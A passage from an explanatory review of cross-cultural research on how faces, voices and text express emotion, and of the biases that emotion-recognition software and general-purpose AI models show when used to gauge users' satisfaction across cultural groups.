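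Mai and colleagues showed 95 Chinese graduate students 20 clips of people smiling and asked whether each smile was real or fake. The students who said they had relied on the eyes were right 70% of the time, compared with 65% for those who said they had relied on the mouth. Among the students who said they had relied on the eyes, those with more collectivist values did better.

The study's results don't fully support its title. More students named the mouth area (48) than the eye area (42), and there were no Western participants, so the study can't show a cultural difference. It also counted a smile as real if it had the raised cheeks of a Duchenne smile, so someone who looks for raised cheeks will score well whether or not the people in the clips were pleased.

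The weight viewers give to raised cheeks may depend on whose face they are judging. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* (Perusquía-Hernández, Ayabe-Kanamura and Suzuki, 2019) reviews research in which participants in mainland China were sensitive to this cue only when they judged French-Canadian smiles. Instructing all labellers to check for raised cheeks would make labels more consistent, but it could also override what local viewers know about local smiles.

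*Visual processing and emotion perception from ingroup and outgroup facial expressions* reports that people can recognize emotions correctly with various patterns of looking. Differences in where people look should matter most when the eyes and mouth give conflicting signals, as in a polite smile with still eyes, or when a mask or a badly placed camera hides one of them.

### Laughter, sighs and tone of voice

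Much of the argument about voices concerns wordless sounds, such as laughs, screams and sighs. Sauter, Eisner and colleagues (2009), in *Universal vocal signals of emotion*, adapted Ekman's story task for 29 Himba and 25 British listeners. Each listener heard a story about an emotional event, then two sounds made by English speakers, and chose the sound that the person in the story would make. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

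The British listeners did better than chance for all nine emotions. The Himba did so for amusement, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise, but not for achievement, relief or sensual pleasure. *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations* reports that Himba and Western listeners each recognized the basic emotions in the other group's sounds.

The Himba didn't recognise a cheer of achievement, a sigh of relief or an appreciative "mmm", which are probably the sounds closest to satisfaction with a good answer. The only positive sound they did recognise was laughter, but people also laugh when a chatbot says something absurd. Sauter and colleagues speculate that many positive signals build bonds within a group, so there may be little need for outsiders to understand them.

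Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, removed the stories and asked 24 Himba and 24 American listeners to name the emotion in each sound. Answers again matched the intended emotion most often for laughter, where 79% of the Himba's answers and 69% of the Americans' fitted amusement. The Himba also called screams fearful, but they used "fear" for many other sounds too. For sounds other than laughter and screams, fewer than 5% of the Himba's answers matched the intended emotion.

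The Himba were better at hearing whether a sound was pleasant than at identifying the specific emotion. Their answers had the right valence 50% of the time, compared with 75% for the Americans. They were also less likely than the Americans to hear relief and sensual pleasure as positive.

In a second experiment, Gendron and colleagues used the stories again and varied the wrong answer. If the Himba heard only valence, they should be able to tell an angry growl from a triumphant "woohoo" but not from a scream. When the two sounds differed only in valence, they chose correctly 61% of the time, modestly above chance. When the sounds differed in both valence and arousal, which ought to be easier, they did no better than guessing. Gendron and colleagues acknowledge that this result was unexpected, and it weakens their case that people perceive valence across cultures. A reply in the same journal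 is titled *Emotional vocalizations are recognized across cultures regardless of the valence of distractors* (2015), so the two sides disagree even about whether the choice of wrong answer explains the earlier result.

Larger studies of more connected populations find more agreement. Brooks and colleagues also studied these wordless sounds, which they call "vocal bursts", with over 16,000 people in the United States, China, India, South Africa and Venezuela. According to a summary of Brooks's *Hume AI Publication in Nature Human Behavior*, they found 24 kinds of vocal burst, with 79% of their emotional meaning preserved across countries. That is higher than the 63% for faces, but it doesn't prove that vocal bursts keep their meaning across cultures better than facial expressions do, because the vocal study didn't include Ethiopia, where several of the facial differences arose.

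Users of voice assistants mostly talk, and tone of speech is a different signal from a wordless sound such as a laugh. Sauter and colleagues point out that speech carries words as well as emotion, so the structure of the language limits how speakers can vary pitch and rhythm. Laukka and Elfenbein's *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* combined 37 studies covering both tone of speech and wordless sounds, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised many positive and negative emotions in speakers from other cultures at better than chance, but were more accurate with speakers from their own.

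The result for positive emotions is more encouraging than the one from Namibia, perhaps because few of the 44 groups were as isolated as the Himba. Still, a product needs to do more than beat chance. The recordings may also understate how well listeners can identify emotions. *Vocal communication across cultures* suggests that posed vocal emotions might be harder to identify across distant cultures than spontaneous ones, because posing relies more on language-specific habits of speech.

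### What labellers can settle

A company with labellers in Lagos and Madrid can run its own judgement experiment by having both teams label recordings from both cities. If the teams disagree about the same users, at least one set of labels is wrong, and the company can learn this without asking any users. It can then find out whether the problem comes from one team, one city's recordings, or a particular combination of the two.

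Even if the teams agree, their labels may be wrong in the same way. In the earlier example of a country where people smile when annoyed, 40% of satisfied users and 35% of annoyed users smile. Out of 100 satisfied and 100 annoyed users, 75 in total would smile. If both teams marked all 75 as satisfied, they would agree perfectly on those users, but 35 of the labels would be wrong.

Perusquía-Hernández and colleagues found that people who coded videos of smiles agreed fairly well about the movements but less well about what lay behind them. Ordinary viewers were poor at telling posed smiles from spontaneous ones. The researchers knew which were which because they had set up the situations that produced the smiles. Sensors that recorded the electrical activity of facial muscles separated the two kinds with 94% accuracy, so the smiles contained information that the viewers had missed. The researchers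 recommend judging whether a smile is spontaneous from how it came about and what the smiling person reports, rather than from an observer's opinion.

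## Studies of what people show when they feel something

In production studies, researchers put people in situations that should please, disgust or annoy them and record how their faces respond. These studies are closer than judgement experiments to how a product with a camera would be used, because the people on screen are reacting to something. But in some of the largest, researchers never asked participants what they felt, so the results show how often people smiled but not how often pleased people did.

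### From stressful films to Olympic finals

In Friesen's classic experiment, Japanese students smiled while watching stressful films when a high-status experimenter was in the room. Software that counted smiles at that point would probably have rated them happier than the American students, although both groups were watching something unpleasant. It is hard to say whether people would mask their feelings in the same way in front of a chatbot, since users may treat it as an authority, as a servant or as if no one were there.

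Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 production studies published between 1972 and 2024, 15 of which recorded spontaneous expressions. They conclude that people in different cultures produce emotional expressions in largely the same way. They found more cultural variation in posed expressions, which people can shape deliberately.

This conclusion supports satisfaction scores less than it seems to, because the review's table lists a cultural difference in 14 of the 21 studies. For spontaneous expressions, these differences are mostly in how often or how strongly people make a movement, which directly affects a score that counts smiles.

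Some differences may appear before a child can talk. In one of the reviewed studies, experimenters held babies' arms still and showed them a growling gorilla (presumably a toy). American babies made more Duchenne smiles than Japanese babies, who made more than Chinese babies. But a later study using the same two procedures with 72 babies found largely similar expressions in all three groups.

In studies of athletes at the 2004 Olympics, those from different cultures made similar faces at the moment of victory or defeat. Within a few seconds, athletes from individualist countries, where people value independence from the group, were showing more of their feelings, and those from collectivist countries were masking more. If people react to chatbots in the same way, the first second of a reaction would be easier to compare across cultures than the next ten. But the studies covered only 84 athletes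 from 35 countries, and an Olympic final stirs stronger feelings than a chatbot's answer.

The presence of others can also affect people's expressions more in one culture than in another. In another study in the review, 81 eight-year-old boys from China and the Netherlands played a computer game. The Chinese boys smiled more intensely in a team than alone, while the Dutch boys smiled about as intensely in both cases. How the two countries compared therefore depended on whether the boys played alone or in a team.

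### Smiling at advertisements

A much larger study found that the setting can reverse a cultural difference. Girard and McDuff's *Historical heterogeneity predicts smiling* describes the study, in which they and Rana el Kaliouby used software to measure the smiles and furrowed brows of 740,984 people in 12 countries as they watched television advertisements, some at home and others in market research facilities. People from more individualist countries furrowed their brows more overall. They also smiled more in the research facilities, but at home people from more collectivist countries smiled more.

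Display rules are a plausible explanation. A research facility is a public place run by strangers, where people from individualist countries may feel free to smile, while people from collectivist countries may smile mostly around family and friends. But the difference could also be due to who took part, since people who own a webcam and agree to use it at home may differ from people who visit a facility.

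In either case, a company shouldn't take a correction from the laboratory and apply it to an AI that people use at home. Suppose that, in a laboratory, 12% of users in country A smile at a good answer, compared with 6% in country B. The company decides to double B's count. At home, the true figures are 6% in A and 8% in B, so the doubled count for B is 16%. The correction has turned a small difference into a large one, and equally satisfied users in A now look far less satisfied. (All these figures are imaginary.)

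The result also fits poorly with the prediction that cultural differences shrink when nobody is watching, because the difference in smiling reversed instead. But people at home may have had family in the room, so the result may not show what people do alone.

In the follow-up, Girard and McDuff studied 866,726 people in 31 countries, this time only in research facilities. They measured the share of each advertisement during which a person smiled, took the person's highest figure, and averaged these figures by country. The average was lowest in Indonesia, at 1.68%, and more than seven times as high in the United States, at 12.53%.

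The contrast between East and West is a poor guide to the countries in between. The figure was 2.78% in Japan and 9.34% in the United Kingdom, as the stereotype would suggest, but it was higher still in Egypt, at 10.89%. It was also more than three times as high in Pakistan (7.81%) as in neighbouring India (2.35%), so a single correction for "Asia" would be badly wrong for Pakistan, India or both.

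The best predictor of smiling was historical heterogeneity, which Girard and McDuff measured as the number of countries that have contributed to a country's present population since 1500. The theory is that people without shared customs had to show their feelings clearly to understand and trust one another. With other factors held constant, people in a country with twice the heterogeneity smiled for about one percentage point more of the advertisement. People in more individualistic countries also smiled more, but individualism did not significantly improve the model's predictions once the other factors were included.

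*Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion* analyzed the Gallup World Poll and found the same pattern in people's reports of whether they had smiled or laughed the day before. Heterogeneity also predicted positive emotion, so part of the difference in smiling could reflect how people feel. If so, a correction that removed the whole difference would also remove real information about their feelings.

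The study of 31 countries can't separate differences in expression from differences in enjoyment. Each country had its own advertisements, 7,875 in all. This avoided language barriers, but some countries may make funnier advertisements than others, as Girard and McDuff acknowledge. The sample sizes were also very uneven, with 332,673 people in India and 897 in the United States.

### Expressions on the web

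Other researchers have collected expressions from the web, where people show their faces for many reasons. In *Cross-Cultural and Cultural-Specific Production and Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion*, Srinivasan and Martinez (2018) had 821 English words for feelings translated into Spanish, Mandarin, Farsi and Russian. They then entered the words in all five languages into search engines in countries where people speak them, and collected about 7.2 million images of faces.

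Software then checked each face for 14 action units. Each unit is either present or absent, so 16,384 (2¹⁴) combinations are possible. The researchers counted a combination as shared if it appeared in at least 100 images from every language group. Only 35 combinations met this threshold, and another 8 reached 100 images in some groups but not all.

The researchers also asked 30 people from each language group to describe the 35 shared expressions in their own words. After related words were merged, the most common answer was the same in all five languages for every expression but one. But viewers agreed much more about some expressions than others, with accuracy ranging from 22% to 89%. Seventeen expressions conveyed happiness, and only one conveyed disgust.

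This is good evidence that certain expressions exist in many places, but it reveals little about how often people make them. An expression could appear in 100 images from the Farsi searches and 50,000 from the English ones and still count as shared. No one knows what the people in the pictures felt, either. Gallant and colleagues point out that such collections mix posed and spontaneous faces, and someone who searches for "joy" will mostly find faces that others have described as joyful.

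The study of 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries looked at context instead (Cowen and Prasad, 2021, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*). One neural network labelled the facial expressions, and another identified the context, such as a wedding or a sporting event. The researchers calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context in 12 world regions, then compared the regions. All 16 expressions they studied had distinct associations with particular contexts, and these held around the world. For example, expressions that people associate with amusement were more common in videos of practical jokes, and expressions of awe were more common in videos of fireworks.

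The network that identified contexts could have used people's faces to do so. If it labelled a video "party" because people were smiling, the labelling itself would make smiles go with parties everywhere. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 3 million other videos, identifying the context only from titles and descriptions, and got similar results.

"Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide" (Cowen et al., 2021) analysed videos from 12 world regions and found that the regions shared 70% of the associations between expressions and contexts. Neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones. This supports the view that expressions have similar uses in many cultures. However, a correlation can be the same in two regions even if people in one of them smile half as much. People also choose which videos to upload, and they are more likely to film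 a wedding than themselves reading a chatbot's advice.

### Matching faces to reported feelings

To find out whether a face reveals a feeling, researchers have to ask people what they felt. Cowen and colleagues did this to compare Japan with North America and Europe, using a collection of recordings called BRAVE (Berkeley Reactions to Affective Video Elicitors). Participants watched short videos of things like births, accidents, pets and practical jokes while a webcam recorded them. After each video, most of them chose the emotions they had felt from the list of 34 and rated the strength of each from 1 to 100. This produced 45,231 reactions to 2,185 videos.

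The researchers then turned each recording into 102 numbers. American raters watched it in two-second segments and marked which of 42 emotions the person seemed to feel. A neural network, trained on labels from English speakers in India, added average and peak scores for 30 expressions. The researchers trained a linear model to predict the average feelings a video evoked, using the numbers for its viewers' faces. They tested the model each time on a video left out of its training.

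Predictions from a recording of one person's face correlated only weakly with the average reported feelings, at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When the researchers averaged the expressions of many people who had watched the same video, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80. Japanese faces were therefore at least as informative as American ones when averaged across many people, even though a single Japanese face was less informative.

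Averaging helps because people's quirks cancel out. A single American recording captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in how Americans on average reacted to the videos, and a single Japanese recording captured 3.1%. If one recording captures a share s, the average of N recordings captures

Ns / (1 + (N − 1)s).

By this formula, capturing 80% of the variation would take about 24 Americans or 125 Japanese people. A monthly satisfaction score can easily average over that many users, but a reward based on a single reaction reflects only one.

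The same formula gives some reason for caution about the Japanese figure of 0.80, which is an estimate of what a much larger group would show. Each video had only 5.6 Japanese reactions on average, enough to capture about 15% of the variation.

Cowen and colleagues next tested whether a model trained on faces from one country worked in the other. A model trained on Japanese faces did fairly well on American ones, with a correlation of 0.54. A model trained on American faces had almost no predictive value for Japanese ones, with a correlation of 0.01.

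They then tried within-group normalisation, subtracting the country's mean from each of the 102 numbers and dividing by the country's standard deviation, a measure of spread. A smile that was large by Japanese standards now counted as much as one that was large by American standards. The American model's score on Japanese faces rose from 0.01 to 0.67, and the Japanese model's score on American faces rose from 0.54 to 0.61. The same step made almost no difference to scores between the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Poland and Portugal.

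A single overall correction, such as doubling every Japanese score, would probably not have worked nearly as well, because overall scale has little effect on a correlation and the differences varied by expression. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe, while a few others were slightly more pronounced in Japan. Normalisation corrected each kind of expression separately, but it also removed any real difference in average feeling between the countries.

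Individuals differed far more than countries did. The researchers compared how well people's reported feelings matched their own expressions, the expressions of others in their country and those of people in the other country. About 70% of the variation in feelings that expressions explained was specific to the individual. The paper's text attributes another 24% to patterns that both countries share and 6% to culture, but a caption gives 19% and 11%.

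The study's results are also discouraging for detecting satisfaction in particular. Satisfaction was one of the 21 kinds of feeling that people reported in both languages, but it wasn't among the 12 that could be distinguished by facial expression. Joy and relief shared an expression, as did sadness and anger. A pleased face might therefore mean that a user was delighted with an answer or only relieved that a long struggle with the software was over.

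The Japanese sample was small and recruited from one website, which limits the study's conclusions about culture. Only 61 people took part in Japan, compared with 1,332 in the English-language survey. Each Japanese participant therefore watched far more videos (274 on average, compared with 31), though Cowen and colleagues found that their expressions didn't fade over time.

Telling participants to use their faces expressively is a bigger problem. Japanese participants may have taken this instruction less literally than Americans did, in which case the difference in intensity may partly reflect how people follow instructions. If they took it more literally, the difference in ordinary life could be even larger. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test whether expressions were equally natural in each culture.

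American raters may also have missed subtle Japanese expressions. Cowen and colleagues report that faces in North America and Europe physically moved more, so the difference didn't come only from how raters perceived them. But Japanese raters might have noticed expressions that none of the English labels described. Some of the researchers, including Brooks, also work for Hume AI, which promotes the study on its website, so they have the same commercial interest in this study.

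A Japanese study without the instruction provides some support. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (Namba, Kabir and colleagues, 2017) analysed secret recordings of Japanese participants watching films meant to evoke surprise, amusement, disgust or sadness. Their facial movements corresponded to their own ratings of 16 emotions. Because the study included only Japanese participants, it can't show whether Japanese faces move less than others when nobody has asked for a performance.

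### How closely faces follow feelings

Researchers call the match between what people feel and what they show "coherence". Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies of six emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise) in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* Their measure of how often an emotion and its predicted expression occur together averaged 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones also counted. The correlation between the strength of a feeling and that of its expression was 0.30. They concluded that these emotions do not reliably produce their predicted expressions.

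A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses found in social and personality psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded two groups of studies from their main analysis of happiness: studies of amusement, and studies that compared the same person's expressions and feelings at different times. The second exclusion matters for AI products because an assistant that sees the same user every day could make that comparison.

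The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as reliable. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a psychological theory but weak for a decision about one person. At that correlation, if feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve, someone who smiles more than the typical user has about a 60% chance of feeling better than the typical user, compared with 50% by chance.

The 35% figure for scowling in anger, which according to Pocket includes partial scowls, is also hard to apply to one person because it is a hit rate and means little without a false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are angry and 35 of them scowl, while 5% of the other 900 scowl because they are concentrating or the screen is too bright. Then 45 of the 80 scowls, more than half, would be false alarms.

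People's expressions may match their feelings better in ordinary use than in a laboratory. A review, *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research*, suggests that spontaneous reactions to products could reveal more about people's feelings than reactions to the abstract situations that psychologists often study. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* provides some evidence from students who used a computer tutor. Facial-recognition software agreed with the students' own reports 75.6% of the time, after the researchers grouped similar emotions together. Agreement was 84% for happiness but only 7% for surprise. It was also higher when students reported strong feelings, which is a problem for a satisfaction score because a correct answer to a routine question seldom causes strong feelings.

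Facial expressions can correlate with people's opinions of an AI's work and still mislead. In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues showed seven people 30 sketches by an AI and recorded their faces by webcam. Expressions of contentment correlated at 0.58 with ratings of the sketches' quality, and expressions of concentration at −0.58. But with a larger group of users, the researchers noticed that people also smiled at the idea of an AI drawing and at their own faces on the screen, and that one user smiled a lot at a scribble.

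People also looked sadder and seemed to concentrate less the more sketches they had seen. A company that compared long-standing users in one country with new users in another could mistake this change for a cultural difference.

### Smiles of frustration

The smiles that Hoque and Picard (2011) recorded at MIT for *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight* suggest that masking is not peculiar to Japan. The students were alone in the room, but the researchers counted their smiles while they were responding to a message that asked them to look at the camera and explain why, unlike most people, they had failed to finish the form in two minutes. They were therefore complaining to someone, if only through a camera.

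This makes an imagined audience a more plausible explanation. Hoque and colleagues cite an experiment by Fridlund in which people watched a pleasant video. Those who believed their friends were watching it in another room smiled as much as those whose friends were beside them. Some of the MIT students likewise opened their complaint with a big social smile and then hardly smiled again.

In a pilot study, many people laughed with embarrassment when the computer first asked them to speak to it, before the form had annoyed anyone. Hoque and Picard therefore added a second question and ignored people's expressions during the first. A product that scored a user's first session would include this laughter and probably count it as delight.

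Raised cheeks, the mark of a Duchenne smile, don't reliably show that a person is pleased. Hoque and colleagues mention an earlier study in which preschool children made more Duchenne smiles when they failed at a task than when they succeeded.

The MIT experiment didn't compare countries, so it can't show where frustrated smiles are most common. It does show that human labellers tend to mistake frustrated smiles for delighted ones more often than the reverse. Ten people who watched silent clips correctly identified 81% of the delighted smiles but only 51% of the frustrated ones. Labellers like these would mark about half the frustrated smiles as happy, so satisfaction scores would be too high in countries where people often smile at a failing computer.

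## Tests of emotion-recognition software across cultural groups

Most emotion-recognition software learns from recordings that people have labelled, so culture affects what it learns through who appears in the recordings, who labels them, what language the labellers work in and which emotions they can choose from. When labellers mistake frustrated smiles for happy ones, the software learns the same mistake.

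EmoNet, a set of tools for recognizing emotion in faces and voices, shows how much a developer has to decide. Intel's *Do They See What We See?* (2025) describes how LAION, an open-source AI community, built it. A language model extracted emotion words from the *Handbook of Emotions*, an English-language reference book, and LAION reduced them to 40 categories with advice from psychologists. A feeling with a name in Tagalog but not in English was unlikely to be included. LAION then used image generators to produce over 203,000 artificial faces, instructing them to vary ethnicity, age and gender, and psychology experts rated 2,500 faces in detail. For speech, LAION used 11 synthetic voices in English, French, German and Spanish.

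Artificial faces protect people's privacy and are easy to balance by ethnicity, but their expressions may not match the culture they are meant to represent. For example, a generator asked for a satisfied Nigerian woman may produce a Nigerian face with a smile copied from American stock photos.

### Faces

In a 2018 audit, Lauren Rhue reported that race influenced the emotions that commercial software detected. Khan and Stinson (2025) point out in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* that the audit used a small set of images and only two racial labels.

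In *Investigating the Role of Culture on Negative Emotion Expressions in the Wild*, Hughson, Javadi and colleagues (2021) trained software to tell anger, contempt and disgust apart in 257 YouTube clips. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The software was right 66% of the time for North Americans, but only 39% for Filipinos and 37% for Persians.

The researchers trained the software on clips from the same culture, labelled by people from that culture, so foreign training data can't explain the low scores. But the clips weren't comparable across cultures, because most of the North American ones came from sources such as reality television and video blogs, while most of the others came from films and popular TV shows. The North Americans in the clips were often disgusted by food, while the Filipinos and Persians were often disgusted by other people's behaviour. A Persian annotator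 also pointed out that hand gestures mattered, but the software ignored them.

The labellers agreed less on clips from some cultures, which makes it hard for software to learn the distinctions they disputed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.83 for the North American clips, 0.59 for the Persian ones and 0.40 for the Filipino ones.

In *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) tested two widely used programs, the commercial FaceReader and the free DeepFace, on posed photographs of Western and Taiwanese faces. FaceReader correctly identified the expression on 99.6% of the Western faces and 89% of the Taiwanese ones, even with its East Asian model. DeepFace's accuracy fell from 87.1% on Western faces to 76.5% on Taiwanese ones.

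FaceReader recognised 95.5% of happy Taiwanese faces, but only 65% of angry ones and 59% of sad ones, compared with at least 98% for each of these emotions on Western faces. If it were equally accurate on real users, a company that measured satisfaction by subtracting angry faces from happy ones would miss about a third of the angry faces in Taiwan and almost none in the West, so it would overestimate how satisfied its Taiwanese users were.

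Li and colleagues conclude that both FaceReader and DeepFace violate measurement invariance, which requires a score to relate to the thing measured in the same way in every group. They make an exception for happiness, which is questionable for DeepFace because it recognised every happy Western face but only 88.5% of the happy Taiwanese ones. Age also explains part of the gap in accuracy between Western and Taiwanese faces. Only the Taiwanese collections included older adults, and FaceReader correctly classified 91.8% of younger Taiwanese faces but 77.3% of older ones. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), which compared several models and collections, found more bias by race than by age.

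Khan and Stinson also examined the training data, sampling 761 photographs from AffectNet and RAF-DB, two popular collections of faces from the web. They judged that 40.9% were posed, using rough clues such as a plain background or a smile without raised cheeks. Only 4% of the sample showed people with the darkest skin tones.

One study tested two emotion-recognition models, each trained on a different dataset, on photographs of people from seven racial groups. Among the white faces that the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 23.4% were smiling. The figure was 33% for Black faces, 35.2% for Indian faces, 35.6% for East Asian faces and 37.7% for Southeast Asian faces.

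These percentages are the share of negative labels that went to smiling faces, not the chance that a model will mistake a smile for a negative emotion. Suppose a model labels 10 of 100 smiling faces as negative in each of two groups. If it also correctly labels 40 unhappy faces in one group and 20 in the other, smiles will make up 20% of the negative labels in the first group and 33% in the second, even though the model misreads smiles at the same rate in both. Khan and Stinson's results suggest a bias but don't measure its size. A better comparison would be the share of all smiling faces in each group that the model labels as negative.

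### General-purpose AI models

A company can also send a user's picture to a general-purpose AI model and ask what the person feels. In a 2026 benchmark by AIMultiple, an analyst site, such models scored between 51% and 67% on 70 photographs, too few to rank them. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash recognised all the happy faces but 18% of the angry ones. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 90% of the happy faces and 30% of the angry ones. The benchmark didn't compare cultures, but a model that misses most anger could overstate users' satisfaction in any culture.

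Comparisons across racial groups have produced conflicting results. Strachan (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on photographs of eyes and found that it interpreted white people's eyes more accurately than other people's. Human participants showed no such difference. However, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of another study, reports that GPT-4o performed consistently on white, Black and Korean eyes. Both studies tested a model that is now old.

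In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (2025), researchers gave four open models 400 neutral faces and about 2,100 descriptions of emotional events, and asked what the people would feel. The models reproduced racial stereotypes, especially in response to cues in the text. Differences in expression can't account for this because every face was neutral.

Some biases affect a satisfaction score more than others. *From Bias to Balance*, a study of four models including GPT-4o and Gemini, reports that the models mistook anger for disgust 2.1 times as often in Black women as in white women. This error would not change the score if a company counts both emotions as dissatisfaction. Mistaking concentration for anger would distort the score far more, because concentration does not imply dissatisfaction.

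*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) audited five models on children's faces and found that accuracy varied more with whether the mouth was open than with race. Average accuracy was 61% for white children, 60% for Black children and 53% for South Asian children, though only ten children were South Asian. It was 69% for closed mouths and 46% for open mouths. The researchers suspect that the adult faces used to train the models rarely showed a dropped jaw except in surprise. If so, software could misclassify expressions in any culture where people tend to smile or laugh with their mouths wide open.

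### Voices

To find out whether a vocal emotion recogniser works across languages, researchers can train it on one language, test it on another, and compare its score with that of a recogniser trained on the test language. Suppose software trained on English scores 50% on Japanese speech. If software trained on Japanese scores 52%, the Japanese recordings are probably difficult, but if it scores 75%, the first program's low score is due to its English training.

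*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) tested the same speech models in several languages and found that they generally recognised emotion best in English and worst in Japanese. The difference could reflect the models' training, the recordings or both. Some models narrowed the gap between male and female speakers in one language but widened it in another, so a correction for English may not work in Japanese.

*Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (Hugging Face, 2026) presents Hume AI's tests of more than 40 voice models. Some relied on the transcript and made little use of tone, pacing and hesitation, so they might treat a confident "yes" and a doubtful one as the same answer. A model like this won't misinterpret an unfamiliar intonation, but it will misjudge satisfaction in any culture where people say "that's fine" when it isn't. The announcement doesn't list the languages tested, and Hume sells this kind of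 evaluation.

Recognition errors can also make users seem more satisfied than they are. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* found that models recognised positive emotions more accurately than negative ones in both gestures and voices, while human participants did not. A company using these models would tend to detect pleased users more reliably than annoyed ones.

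### Text

Wording can differ between cultural groups even within one language and one city. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied tweets from Los Angeles in both general American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Three African American AAVE speakers and nine people who don't speak AAVE labelled 875 tweets. For tweets with many AAVE features, the researchers treated only the AAVE speakers' labels as correct.

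SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60% of those in the dialect. GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often in the dialect. Swearing seems to be part of the reason, because it influenced the models and the outsiders more than it influenced the dialect's speakers. Someone who types "damn, that's a good-ass recipe" is pleased with the recipe, but a classifier may respond only to the swearing.

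The exact ratios are uncertain because only three speakers of the dialect took part and one person alone labelled about a quarter of the dialect tweets. The speakers marked more of almost every emotion than outsiders did, including anger, so the two groups apparently disagreed about which tweets were angry.

To compare languages, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, wrote short scenarios and asked native speakers of seven languages how the person in each would feel. They then tested whether 17 AI models could predict the most common answer from 14 emotions. These are the percentages that three of the models got right on scenarios without images:

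| Language | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arabic | 49.7 | 51.5 | 46.6 |
| Chinese | 47.5 | 43.1 | 40.3 |
| English | 61.8 | 57.5 | 53.7 |
| Hindi | 44.0 | 51.3 | 47.5 |
| Japanese | 29.6 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Spanish | 33.6 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Swahili | 38.3 | 46.5 | 50.4 |

All three models did best in English, but their results in other languages varied so much that no single correction for Spanish or Japanese would suit them all. Prompting in the local language didn't reliably help. On Japanese scenarios with images, Google's Gemma 3 was right 30% of the time when prompted in Japanese, 39% in Arabic and 44% in English.

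Dai and colleagues tested older models and deliberately made the test hard by discarding scenarios for which AI models predicted the same emotion in every language. The scores therefore don't show how often a model would misread an ordinary message. Predicting how someone would feel at a funeral also differs from working out whether a user liked an answer. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports that CuLEmo, a 2025 benchmark, also showed large differences between languages.

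Even with the same texts, the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Kim (2026), in *Robust to Which Measure?*, analysed 351,734 stories about relationships to see whether more complex stories were more emotional. The correlation between complexity and emotion was −0.061 when Kim averaged the positive and negative scores of a story's sentences and then ignored the sign, but 0.186 when Kim ignored the signs before averaging. Taking the square root of the average squared score gave 0.220.

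The results differ because praise and complaint can cancel out in the net score. Suppose a user writes one sentence that scores +0.8 and another that scores −0.6. The net score, averaged over the two sentences, is 0.1, but the average size of the scores, ignoring sign, is 0.7. A second user who writes two mildly pleased sentences, each scoring +0.3, gets 0.3 on both measures. The second user therefore looks more emotional than the first by net score but less emotional by average size.

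Kim's correlations are all small, and the study didn't compare cultures. But if people in one country often mix praise with criticism and people in another don't, which country appears more emotional could depend on the measure used. A company should check that its ranking of countries stays the same under a different measure before it looks for a cultural explanation.

### Why scores differ between groups

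A recogniser may do worse on one group because it was trained on too few examples from that group, because people outside the group labelled them, or because the group expresses emotion differently. To tell these causes apart, researchers should change one thing at a time. They can add recordings from the group or have its members relabel the existing ones. If the gap remains after both changes and the recordings are comparable, a real difference in expression is the most likely explanation.

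The amount of data can't be the whole story. Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Universality*, collected 23,934 video clips and trained a separate model for each of four groups. These are their scores, averaged over seven expressions:

| Group | Clips | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| African | 6,951 | 60.4% |
| South Asian | 6,626 | 58.3% |
| Caucasian | 5,801 | 63.1% |
| East Asian | 4,556 | 60.6% |

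The two groups with the most clips had the lowest scores. Their clips came from YouTube, while the other groups' clips came from an existing collection of film clips, so the lower scores don't prove that these two groups' expressions are harder to recognise.

The Los Angeles tweets are better evidence that outsiders' labels matter, because insiders and outsiders judged the same tweets differently. *ArtECulture* (2026), a benchmark of emotional responses to art, avoids this problem by collecting labels from native speakers of three languages and keeping each group's labels separate. An artwork can therefore have a different correct answer in each culture.

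Expression itself also differs across cultures, as shown by the American model that failed on Japanese faces until Cowen and colleagues rescaled its inputs. The same expression can also have different social meanings. According to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a review, Western viewers often associate broad smiles with competence, while Eastern viewers may associate them with naivety or incompetence. People who expect to be judged this way may have good reason to smile less at a helpful answer.

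### Would more diverse data solve the problem?

More diverse training data should help when a model has been trained on few examples of an expression. But if the expression means different things in different places, such data can't help a single model that has no information about where the user is from.

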